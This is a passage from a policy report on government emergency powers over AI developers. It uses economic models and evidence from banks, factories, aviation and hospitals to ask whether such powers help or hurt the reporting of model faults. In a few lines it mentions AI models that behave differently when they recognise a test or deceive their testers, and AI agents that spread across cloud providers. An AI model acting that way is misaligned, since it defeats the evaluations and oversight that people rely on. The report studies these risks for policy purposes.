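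The security argument is the strongest of these, but a government does not need to own a developer to make it more secure. It can order the developer to improve its security, vet its staff and use protected data centres, and can pay for some of this if necessary. The argument about racing applies mainly to competition within one country. A national project might hurry even more if its leaders believed a foreign rival was close behind.

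The main objection to nationalisation is that it would give a few officials control of an extremely powerful technology. The research organisation Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concludes that merging the leading efforts would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. Several companies can at least compete with and expose one another. A state that owned the only leading developer would also be regulating itself, as Michigan was when it ran Flint.

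The practical objections are cost and the loss of staff. In jhallard's view, if a government put enough pressure on a laboratory to control it, the best researchers would leave and take the laboratory's lead with them. Losing the lead would matter less to someone who wanted AI development to slow down, but the danger would move with the researchers if they went to a less careful company or country.

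Governments can also become owners gradually. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government has acquired stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year. The first was 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. Klaassen describes these purchases as bids for control with no exit strategy. They are not takeovers, but a government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to be lenient about its safety problems.

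Drafters of emergency powers can leave this argument open by allowing a temporary takeover and requiring a separate Act, with its own debate and budget, before the state keeps anything. Britain did pass a separate Act for British Steel, but by then the government had been paying to run the plant for 15 months. On 14 September 2026, two months after that nationalisation, the government said it would also acquire Speciality Steel UK, which was already in liquidation. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, expected this to cost about £350 million, according to LBC's *Government to take over Speciality Steel UK*. He said he would ideally like the company to be privately owned, but he had doubts about how the only reported bidder would finance its offer. The bidder said its plan was fully funded and would have cost taxpayers nothing.

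## Why a power to intervene can change what is reported

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in one of its models has to decide whether to tell an authority that could suspend the model or take over the company. Economists have modelled similar choices for decades, usually those of polluters, sellers or company managers. Their models show when a new power is likely to increase or reduce reporting, but only experience in other industries can show how large the effects are.

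### Reporting a fault or hiding it

Suppose the authority would respond to a report by suspending a product for four weeks, and the product earns $100 million a week. Reporting would then cost the developer $400 million. Call this cost R. If the developer hides the fault, the authority may find it anyway, with probability q. The developer then suffers the same suspension and also pays a penalty, F, for hiding the fault. On average, hiding costs q(R + F), so reporting pays if

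R ≤ q(R + F)

If q is 10%, F has to be at least $3.6 billion, because 10% of $4 billion is $400 million. Under the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, only a company with a turnover of at least $120 billion could owe that much. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would owe at most $1.5 billion, so reporting would pay only if q were at least 21%. The maximum penalty for failing to report under the AI Kill Switch Act would be $2 million a day, or $200 million over 100 days, which would be enough only if q were at least about 67%.

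Reducing R greatly lowers the penalty needed. If the authority restricted only the faulty feature, at a cost to the developer of $50 million, a penalty of $450 million would be enough at a q of 10%. This assumes that a developer caught hiding the fault faces the same restriction, plus the penalty. If the authority instead imposed the $400 million suspension on developers caught hiding faults, the penalty would need to be only $100 million.

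The inequality follows Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their basic model, someone who has caused harm reports it if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the sanction for hiding it multiplied by the chance of detection. The model assumes that people care only about the average sanction they face, and that the authority does not examine anyone who reports. A cautious company would report somewhat more readily, because reporting replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one. The AI version also assumes that the developer already knows about the fault, gets no help from the authority and loses nothing from the fault itself.

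In the original model, the authority can choose how much a person who reports must pay. An AI regulator has less freedom because its response must also deal with the danger. If only a full suspension is safe, officials can't encourage reports by imposing a lighter restriction that costs the developer $50 million.

A milder response also gives developers less reason to prevent faults. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a serious fault by 20 percentage points. A developer that expected to report the fault and lose $400 million would spend up to $80 million on the precaution, but one that expected to lose $50 million would spend at most $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem by setting the sanction for reporting equal to the average cost of hiding, so the incentive to avoid harm stays the same.

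They also point out that some people stay silent because they know detection is unlikely in their own case. An authority might find 21% of all hidden faults, but a developer may know that only three loyal engineers have noticed this one. If the chance of detecting this fault, q, is 2%, the penalty F would have to be $19.6 billion to deter the developer from hiding it.

A fine can't take more than a company has. Suppose a start-up is worth $300 million and reporting would lead to a suspension that bankrupts it. Hiding the problem at least gives it a chance of survival, so no fine on the company can make reporting the better choice. Penalties for executives might still work. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the threat of prison for people who hide harm makes self-reporting work better. In their basic model everyone reports, so nobody goes to prison.

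That changes if investigators make mistakes. All the guilty would still have confessed, so anyone punished for hiding something would be innocent. An AI developer that honestly failed to notice what its agents were doing could look much like one that hid it. A drafter who wants severe penalties for hiding faults therefore needs to define carefully what counts as knowing about them.

### Why reassuring reports are vague

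A developer can also report a fault but play it down. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. If the two want similar but not identical decisions, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof but confirms the theorem.

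Suppose the risk from a fault is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The authority wants its response to match the risk, while the developer wants a response that is milder by an amount b. If the risk is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the developer wants a response of 0.5, and it would report 0.5 if officials believed its reports. Officials would expect this and add 0.1, so the developer would report an even lower number. Officials would soon stop believing exact numbers, but they could still believe rough categories.

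The table uses a formula from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), in which each category is 4b wider than its neighbour. The last two columns show the typical gap between the response and the real risk (the square root of the average squared gap).

| b | Credible reports, and the risks they cover | Typical gap if the authority decides | Typical gap if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Low: 0 to 0.53; medium: 0.53 to 0.87; high: 0.87 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
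| 0.1 | Low: 0 to 0.7; high: 0.7 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The "low" category is always the widest, because every developer would like officials to think its risk is lower. Suppose b is 0.1 and "low" meant anything below 0.4. Officials would respond to "low" with 0.2 and to "high" with 0.7, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer with a risk of 0.45 would want a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so it would falsely report "low". The category has to widen until its upper limit is 0.7, where developers just above the limit no longer gain from a false report. No developer wants to exaggerate its risk, so a report of high risk can be more precise.

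A power to intervene makes reports vaguer if it raises b, the gap between the response officials choose and the one the developer wants. A developer may not care much if officials who can only publish advice are slightly too worried, but the gap may be much larger when they can shut down its main product. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the medium category disappears. A power need not have this effect if the developer expects officials to use it roughly as the developer would, so clear and narrow criteria can make reports more informative.

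Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that the model assumes lying carries no penalty, either at the time or afterwards. A developer could be fined for a false statement that an investigator can check against a system log, so the assumption describes such statements poorly. It better describes a statement such as "we consider the risk manageable", which is very hard to prove false. Crawford also notes that useful communication is never guaranteed. If officials ignore everything a developer writes, the developer has no reason to write anything useful, and the officials then have no reason to start reading.

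An audience may reduce credible reporting further. In an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a witness raises the effective bias from b to b + b². When b is 0.08, this reduces the number of credible reports from three to two. The effect is small and the example is abstract, but it suggests that a developer may tell officials more in private than in a report the officials will publish.

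Officials and developers also deal with each other repeatedly. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that very patient parties can sustain full honesty if the receiver, here the authority, compromises. For a risk of 0.6 and a b of 0.1, the authority would choose a response between 0.55 and 0.6, which is below its own preference but closer to it than to the developer's. This depends on both sides expecting to deal with each other for a long time, and a developer about to run out of money may not expect that.

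### When the authority should leave the decision alone

If reports are too vague to be much use, the authority can let the developer decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that someone in charge does better to delegate to a better-informed agent, as long as the conflict between their interests is small enough relative to the uncertainty of the person in charge. The table shows why. When b is 0.1, the developer's decision is always too mild by 0.1, but it uses everything the developer knows. The authority's decision has no bias, but it typically misses by 0.18 because the reports are rough. In this example, the authority does better deciding for itself only when b is above about 0.29.

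Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the person in charge unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That counts against giving officials a veto over every routine safety decision. A developer choosing between two ways to fix a minor bug probably wants much the same result as the authority, and knows far more about the bug.

The argument is much weaker for serious dangers. The calculation assumes that a response that is too strong does as much harm as one that is too weak by the same amount, but needlessly suspending a safe model is usually much less harmful than leaving a catastrophic one running. It also uses the same b for every risk, although a developer will probably disagree with officials most strongly when officials want to stop its best product.

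Many emergency decisions are also yes-or-no choices. According to *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed decision-maker facing such a choice gets the same outcome from listening to the agent as from delegating the decision. In that case, an authority loses no information by keeping the power to block a release.

Delegation can also affect what the developer learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to investigate. If the expert makes the decision, he learns only what he needs for his own best choice. If he has to persuade someone else, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and in those cases the other person does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. A developer allowed to decide might study whether a fault would upset paying customers, and spend little time on whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

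The government and the developer could also share control. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that sharing control improves communication when the two sides' activities are complementary, meaning that each is worth more if the other goes well. It makes communication worse when one activity can replace the other. After an attack by AI agents, for example, the developer's work to stop the agents and the government's work to warn victims are probably complementary, so running the response together might help.

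### Not looking

A developer can report or hide only the faults it knows about, and it can often avoid finding them. Suppose a thorough test has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault. As before, R is $400 million and q is 10%, and the penalty for hiding is $3.6 billion, just enough to make reporting no worse than hiding. A developer that runs the test has an expected loss of $80 million (20% of $400 million), whether it reports the fault or hides it. A developer that skips the test can't be penalized for hiding a fault it doesn't know about. It loses $400 million only if there is a fault and the authority finds it, so its expected loss is 20% × 10% × $400 million, or $8 million.

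The developer therefore saves $72 million, plus the cost of the test, by not running the test. A higher penalty F would not help, because it applies only to developers that hide what they know.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found a similar paradox among sellers of consumer goods: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, and the seller can avoid this suspicion by testing and publishing. When disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller can plausibly say that it never ran a test, because it would have had to publish the result. Buyers then have less reason to treat silence as bad news.

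The same could happen with AI if officials gave untested models the benefit of the doubt. A law can reduce the problem by requiring developers to test as well as report. The authority can find a missing test far more easily than a hidden fault, because it only has to ask for the result. If it were certain to notice a missing test, a penalty slightly above $72 million plus the cost of the test would be enough to deter the developer in this example from skipping it.

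A developer that is required to test can still test badly. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) explains that someone who would withhold details does better not to collect them, because studying the problem in less detail achieves the same result with less effort. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. A developer might choose a test that shows its model is below a danger threshold but not how far below.

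Complete ignorance would be bad for business, though, because a developer has to find most ordinary faults to make a product that works. It also wants to know about a model's valuable abilities, such as finding bugs in software, even when they are dangerous. A developer is most tempted not to check for things customers would never notice, such as a model behaving differently when it recognises a test.

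### A board that would rather not hear

Bad news may also fail to reach a company's directors from the engineers who find a fault. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) model a chief executive whose board both advises and monitors him. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. He may tell an independent board less because it monitors him more strictly. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

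But what is best for the company's owners is not necessarily best for everyone else. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model gain little if the board hears about every fault but does nothing.

A reporting duty backed by strong powers can make a chief executive treat even a friendly board like a tough one. Telling the directors about a fault may start a deadline like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, so the chief executive has a reason to wait until the engineers are certain. The directors may be happy to wait too, because a director who has never heard of a fault is less likely to be penalised for hiding it, though this goes beyond what Adams and Ferreira modelled. This can happen without anyone ordering a cover-up, for example if the board asks for shorter safety summaries and the staff who write them learn which details to leave out.

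A law could treat what any responsible employee knows as the company's knowledge. Directors would then gain less by staying ignorant, but engineers might become more careful about what they write down.

An authority that both gives technical advice and issues orders faces a similar problem. As with resident evaluators, separating the advisers from the enforcement staff only partly helps, because developers still need another reason to disclose an imminent danger.

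### How a threat can bring in more reports

A power to investigate can itself give developers a reason to report, because inspectors who can read logs and interview engineers are more likely to find what a developer conceals. If this raises the chance of detection, q, from 10% to 40%, the penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than concealment falls from $3.6 billion to $600 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined more than twice that $600 million under the EU's maximum.

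A power to take over a company can raise F if the law allows takeovers only of developers that deliberately hide a danger. If F were $10 billion, roughly the shareholders' loss in the earlier example of a 90-day takeover, a developer would be better off reporting a fault even if q were only 4%.

That threat has to be believable. If developers think there is only a one in ten chance that officials would go ahead, their expected loss is $1 billion, and q has to be about 29%. If the state has to compensate the owners in full, shareholders may lose almost nothing, although the managers could still lose their jobs.

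When the threat works, developers report, so officials rarely have to carry it out, but they still have to keep examining developers. When Kaplow and Shavell extended their model to several degrees of harm, the best policy was to examine most often the people who reported nothing, and least often those who admitted the worst harm. Suppose a serious fault costs a developer $400 million if it reports it, a minor one costs $50 million, and the most it can lose is $1.9 billion. Their formula gives a 21% chance of examination for a developer that reports nothing and 19% for one that reports a minor fault. If officials never examined developers that reported minor faults, a developer could report one to distract them from a much worse fault.

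Research on financial disclosure also supports the use of threats. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model companies that risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. These companies publish less of their good news, but the model still suggests that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because bad financial news often shows up later in a company's accounts or share price, while a fault in an AI model may never be discovered.

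A developer may also report because it needs help that only a government can give. If a foreign intelligence service steals its model weights, the government may be able to identify the thieves. If its agents spread to computers at three cloud providers, an authority could order all three to act at once. Let H be the value of this help, and suppose only developers that report get it. Reporting then pays if R − H ≤ q(R + F). If R is $400 million, q is 10% and there is no penalty, H has to be at least $360 million. An incident that the developer can't stop alone and that costs it $50 million a day would reach $360 million in just over a week.

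Sometimes people inside a company want an intervention, as Nexperia's executives did when they went to court. An AI developer that wants to pause a dangerous line of research but fears losing its lead might welcome an order that also covers its rivals. It would be much less willing to report if it expected to be the only one to stop.

A developer needs help most once an emergency has begun, but it may lose days trying to solve the problem alone. The help also has to be good enough to be worth asking for, and a government with no engineers who understand the system can't offer much, even if the law provides for generous help.

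### Which effect is stronger

A new law may change both the cost of reporting a fault and the chance that a hidden one is discovered. The table shows four hypothetical laws, each with a $1.5 billion penalty for hiding a fault.

| What the authority can do | Cost of reporting | q | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict one feature | $50 million | 10% | $155 million | Report |
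| Suspend the whole product | $400 million | 10% | $190 million | Hide |
| Suspend the product, and keep inspectors at the company | $400 million | 25% | $475 million | Report |
| Suspend the product, but for a shorter time if the developer reports | $150 million | 10% | $190 million | Report |

If the legislature adds only a power to suspend the product, developers stop reporting. They may still report if it also adds inspectors or a milder response for developers that report. A drafter therefore has to check whether a bill raises q enough to offset any increase in R.

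Raising q is usually more promising than raising F. At a q of 50%, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile equals R. At 10% it is nine times R, and at 2% it is 49 times R. A second source, such as a whistleblower, a customer or a resident inspector, can let the authority learn of a problem without the developer's report. This raises q without making the authority's response any harsher.

The value of q also depends on the kind of fault. When AI agents attack another company, the victim will often speak up, as Hugging Face did. A worrying result from an internal test has no victim, and perhaps a dozen people know about it. Strong powers are therefore unlikely to reduce reports of attacks on outsiders by much, and may well increase them. They are more likely to discourage developers from reporting internal test results, which could have warned the authority before anyone got hurt. Suppose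 q is 2% for such a result, and a developer caught hiding it would face a $1.5 billion penalty and a suspension costing $400 million. The developer will report the result only if reporting costs it $38 million or less.

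## What happened to reporting in banks, industry, aviation, hospitals and councils

The economic models predict that organisations will report less when reporting has worse consequences for them, unless the authority is likely to find out anyway. Researchers have data on this from several industries, but almost none of it isolates the effect of a power to take over an organisation. Most of it concerns narrower measures, such as demands for more capital, inspections or threats to a manager's job. These measures can also worsen the consequences of reporting bad news, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a frontier developer might do.

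### Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators make large banks hold capital against possible losses on the bonds, shares and currencies they trade. Under the rules of the 2000s, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed. The model estimated value at risk, an amount that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital, so a bank short of capital had a reason to keep the estimate low.

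Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared banks' figures with their later losses to test whether banks did this. A "breach" is a day when a bank loses more than its figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter. This holds however much risk a bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure. The sample covered 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations.

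The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the expected number. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower (a typical-sized difference in this sample), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all of them. The figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them, in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In that quarter, the same difference in equity went with 4.35 extra breaches.

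The rules penalised banks for breaches, but this may not have been enough to offset the capital a bank saved by understating its risk. A bank that truthfully reported a value at risk of $100 million a day needed about $949 million of capital, because the rules multiplied the daily figure by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure, then multiplied the result by three. If it reported $80 million instead, it needed only $759 million. A lie of that size is plausible, since Begley and colleagues estimate, on some simplifying assumptions, that a bank with one standard deviation less equity understated its risk by about 20%.

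After ten or more breaches in a year, the multiplier rose from three to four. A bank that still reported $80 million then needed $1,012 million in capital, only $63 million more than an honest bank. Regulators could also stop it from using its own model, which would have been a harsher penalty. But any penalty came months later, when the bank might be able to raise capital more cheaply. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting does not include this delay.

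Banks with up to four breaches in a year faced no special scrutiny, while those with five to nine faced extra questions and a higher multiplier. Begley and colleagues found that banks with three or fewer breaches in the previous three quarters, which could expect to stay below five, averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. One explanation is that a bank already heading for extra scrutiny had less to lose from another breach. The same could be true of an AI developer already under an order, if the penalties don't keep rising.

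This comparison is the weakest part of the study. Only 24 observations fall in the group with four to eight breaches, and a bank whose model has just failed several times may simply have a bad model. The study argues that model quality is unlikely to change suddenly at the regulators' dividing line, which is reasonable, but 24 observations are too few to settle the question.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) supports the wider finding with a different study design. It compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same company together, and found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk. The banks were estimating the risk of the same loan, so the difference can't come from having chosen different borrowers.

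AI developers largely choose the method for assessing their own models, as banks do when they calculate value at risk. But a bank's figure can be checked against its trading losses every day, while a developer could understate the chance of a rare catastrophe for years before anything happened to contradict it.

### Hidden losses before a deadline

The studies of trading risk compare banks that happened to have more or less capital. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told the largest banks in each country to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012, which created something closer to an experiment. In *When Losses Turn into Loans*, Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2023) studied the effect in Portugal by comparing banks that were left well short of the required capital with banks that the demand barely affected or didn't cover.

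To do this, they needed a way to detect losses that banks had not reported. Portuguese banks told the central bank every month how long each company's loans had been overdue. The longer a loan had been overdue, the more money the bank had to set aside. If a loan was two months overdue in March and the company paid nothing, it should have been reported as three months overdue in April. In the 2018 working version, Blattner and colleagues describe an algorithm that flags balances whose reported time overdue was shorter than it should have been. A bank could understate this time by not updating it, by averaging old missed payments with newer ones, or by lending the company new money to pay off the oldest part of its debt.

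Hidden losses were rising at a similar rate in both groups before the announcement. They then rose sharply at the banks that were short of capital and stayed high until the June deadline, when those banks reversed the extra delay. Changes in their borrowers' finances are unlikely to explain this, because the borrowers would have had to get worse and then better on exactly those dates. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because the banks held back loans most often just before they would have had to set aside more money.

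The main weakness is that the algorithm infers the hidden losses rather than observing them. Inspectors found almost €4 billion of unreported losses at Portugal's eight largest banking groups during this period, so such losses existed, but this does not show that the capital demand caused them. The affected banks were also few, larger than the rest, and expecting a rescue. The government gave them €6 billion of capital at the deadline, so they may have been gambling, at the taxpayer's risk, that their weakest borrowers would recover.

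Hiding losses also affected whom the banks lent to. If a bank stopped lending to a struggling company, the company might go bankrupt and expose the loss. The affected banks therefore cut lending overall but lent more to companies whose losses they had hidden. The published study estimates that the resulting waste accounts for about 22% of the fall in Portugal's productivity in 2012. An AI developer that had hidden a fault could have a similar reason to keep offering the model, because withdrawing it would prompt people to ask why.

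The demand raised real capital by less than the headline ratios suggested. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, studied the same exercise across Europe and found that the average participating bank raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. About 0.80 points of this, or 40%, came from smaller regulatory adjustments, which are mostly amounts a bank must deduct from its capital before calculating the ratio. National supervisors had considerable discretion over what they would accept, and a supervisor who has publicly demanded a ratio may not check closely how a bank reached it.

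### Strict supervisors and corrected accounts

Supervisors can also make reports more accurate. Costello, Granja and Weber's *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (2019) measured how strictly American bank regulators enforced capital rules, then examined how often banks had to correct the financial reports they file with those regulators. The study covered commercial banks from 2001 to 2010 and concentrated on errors that had overstated a bank's capital, according to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*

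Strict regulators were more likely to enforce corrections. The difference was greatest shortly before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets. This is encouraging, because a regulator might have been lenient with weak banks at such times for fear of causing a panic.

A correction shows that somebody caught the error, though, not that the bank volunteered it. If strict regulators frightened banks into getting their accounts right the first time, there would be fewer errors to correct, and the study would understate the benefit. If they also made banks hide errors more carefully, the errors that nobody found would not appear in the data. The study does support the conclusion that an authority with examiners and access to the books can get a more accurate account from a reluctant bank.

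### What banks paid to avoid asking for help

The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to sound banks that are short of cash. But many banks fear that regulators and investors will see borrowing from it as a sign of weakness, a problem economists call stigma.

In December 2007 the Federal Reserve also began to auction loans through the Term Auction Facility. A bank that bid more at auction than the discount window's rate must have been paying to avoid the window. *Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid it, rising to 1.26 points after Lehman's bankruptcy. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is roughly $340,000 before the bankruptcy and $980,000 after.

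Hu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* that banks used the auctions readily, even though the discount window had the same borrowing requirements. One likely reason is that many banks took part in an auction on the same day and received the money a few days later, so a bid did not suggest that a bank was in trouble. A bank that went to the discount window went alone and needed cash at once.

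Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found clear evidence that the stigma also persisted after the crisis, despite the Federal Reserve's attempts to reform the discount window.

None of this research cleanly separates the fear of regulators from the fear of investors, and a bank that needs cash has not necessarily done anything wrong. Still, the sums suggest that a government can't assume an offer of help will be enough to make a developer come forward. If only developers in trouble call the government's technical team, a call reveals that the developer is in trouble. A developer might call earlier if every developer already met the team monthly.

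### American factories that reported themselves

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and fixes a violation of environmental law at one of its own sites can get a much smaller penalty. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared data on the companies that used the policy with the agency's enforcement record. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

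This fits the prediction that a credible threat leads companies to report violations when reporting brings a milder response than being caught. But inspectors tend to go where they expect problems, and a site with more problems has more to report. Short and Toffel could compare facilities with similar histories, but they could not observe violations that neither the company nor the agency had found.

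A larger doubt concerns what the companies reported. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those the agency detected itself. The two groups were very different. More than 90% of the reported violations concerned paperwork, such as a missing record or a late form.

There are several possible reasons for this. Paperwork errors are easy to find and admit. Looking for a serious problem costs money, and Pfaff and Sanchirico note that it can also make a regulator more likely to learn of the problem, for example because a disgruntled employee could pass on what the investigation finds. They also suggest that some companies may have reported trivial violations to distract the agency. That could have worked, since the agency later inspected facilities that reported themselves less often. The study didn't formally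 test these explanations.

A government that judged an AI reporting law by the number of reports could easily make the same mistake. It would take five hundred reports about late documents as a sign of openness, even if nobody had reported a model that deceived its testers.

### Random inspections in California

Most of these studies face the problem that regulators pay most attention to organisations that already look bad. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem because California's safety agency had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. The study compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

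Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages, or damaged the companies' credit ratings.

The study measured safety rather than candour, and its injury figures depend on reports. An employer that had just met an inspector might have discouraged workers from filing claims. The two results make it less likely that this explains the whole drop in injuries. If costs fell by 26% and injuries by 9%, the average injury cost about 19% less, so the expensive injuries must have fallen most. Those are the hardest to hide, because a worker with a crushed hand goes to hospital. It would be much easier to suppress reports of minor injuries such as sprained wrists, but that would have pushed the average cost up.

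This study is the best designed of the group, but its evidence is the least direct. It gives a drafter some reason to think that inspections make an organisation safer without visibly harming it. It provides no evidence about stronger powers, because an inspector who can fine an employer for an unguarded saw is a much smaller threat than an official who can shut down a company's main product.

### Denmark's law on aviation reports

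Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about near misses that nobody else noticed. Aviation authorities want to hear about them because the same mistake may cause a crash next time. In Denmark, the number of reports fell sharply after one change in how people who reported were treated, and rose sharply after another.

In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to release the contents of pilots' reports under the country's freedom of information law. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, says that operators complained and that the accident investigation body stopped sharing supplementary information with the authority. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

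The authority then asked for a new law, and the Danish parliament passed one unanimously. From August 2001, pilots, controllers and others had to report events that might have affected safety. In return, the authority had to keep the reports confidential, and nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of their own report. An official who broke confidentiality committed an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

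Two years later, the Danish authority wrote in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that reports about flight operations had risen by more than 75%. It received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Nearly 870 of these (about 24%) came from air traffic control, and many were of a kind that controllers had not reported before.

The rise in reporting lasted, and by late March 2007 the authority had collected 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. The reports revealed cases in which aircraft had strayed onto runways, or nearly had, so the authority ran a campaign about the problem in autumn 2002. Reported cases among private flyers rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to nine in 2006. Since the total number of reports held up, the fall probably reflects better flying more than reluctance to report.

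Some of the 75% increase may, however, have been a recovery from the damage of 1997, because the starting point was unusually low. For example, if pilots filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, and the number was still 50 just before the new law, a 75% rise would bring it only to about 88, which is below the 1996 level.

The law also made reporting compulsory on the same day that it began protecting people who reported, and the authority introduced new forms and categories at the same time. There was no comparison with a country that made reporting compulsory without protecting people who reported, or protected them without making it compulsory. All the figures come from the authority that had proposed the system.

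The fall after 1997 is in some ways better evidence than the rise after 2001. Only one thing appears to have changed, and a freedom of information rule forced that change, not an expectation by the authority that reports would fall. The fall also matches experience elsewhere. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that became confidential received many more reports, and that reports fell dramatically or nearly stopped when courts threatened to expose the people who had made them. But their summary relies on several separate cases, and people are more likely to write about a reporting system that succeeded.

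The Danish law mostly protects individuals who report a mistake they made or saw. An airline doesn't lose its licence because a pilot reports a wrong turn on a taxiway. The Danish experience is therefore a better guide to how an engineer at an AI company would use a protected reporting channel than to what the company would do if its own report could lead to a shutdown.

### English hospitals under threat of dismissal

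In 2004 Denmark extended compulsory but unpunished reporting to its hospitals. England was taking nearly the opposite approach with hospital managers. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave every trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals, or an ambulance service) an annual rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them about waiting times (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Twelve hospital trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

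*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and collected evidence on whether trusts had cheated. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. At some services, recorded times bunched just under eight minutes, with far fewer just above, a pattern that traffic would not produce. Emergency departments had to see patients and either admit or discharge them within four hours. Official figures showed nearly all of them doing so, but when an inspectorate surveyed patients, nearly a quarter said they had been there longer.

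Auditors also found some outright falsification. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. The following year the Audit Commission, which then audited local public bodies, spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three.

Nobody can combine these separate pieces of evidence into an estimate of how inaccurate the figures were. Patients may remember a three-hour wait as a four-hour one. Also, nobody measured cheating before the star ratings, so some of it may have begun before the threat of dismissal.

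The threat also achieved much of what ministers wanted. A summary of Bevan's research by his university, LSE, quotes Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the approach worked in England and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". A manager who fears for his job may hire more surgeons and also alter the records.

In the Stafford Hospital scandal, the pressure reached people much further down the hierarchy. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told a public inquiry that senior nurses had got staff to record false waiting times so that the hospital would appear to meet the four-hour target. Staff there feared losing their jobs if patients stayed too long. Donnelly filed dozens of incident reports about the department, with little effect. The managers who received them would also have had to answer for the problems she reported.

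In 2013 the government introduced a regime for failing trusts that is closer to a step-in power. A trust in "special measures" got an improvement director from outside and often new leaders. English hospitals have long sent incident reports to a national database, but the reports from these trusts would be easy to misread. A rise after the intervention might mean that more patients were coming to harm, or that the new managers had encouraged staff to speak up. Either way, it would not show whether fear of special measures had kept people quiet beforehand.

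A better test would compare reports of near misses with reports of deaths in the months before an inspection that a trust had reason to fear. Staff can leave out a near miss far more easily than a death. If reports of near misses fell while reports of deaths did not, fear would be a plausible explanation.

### Councils that put off asking for help

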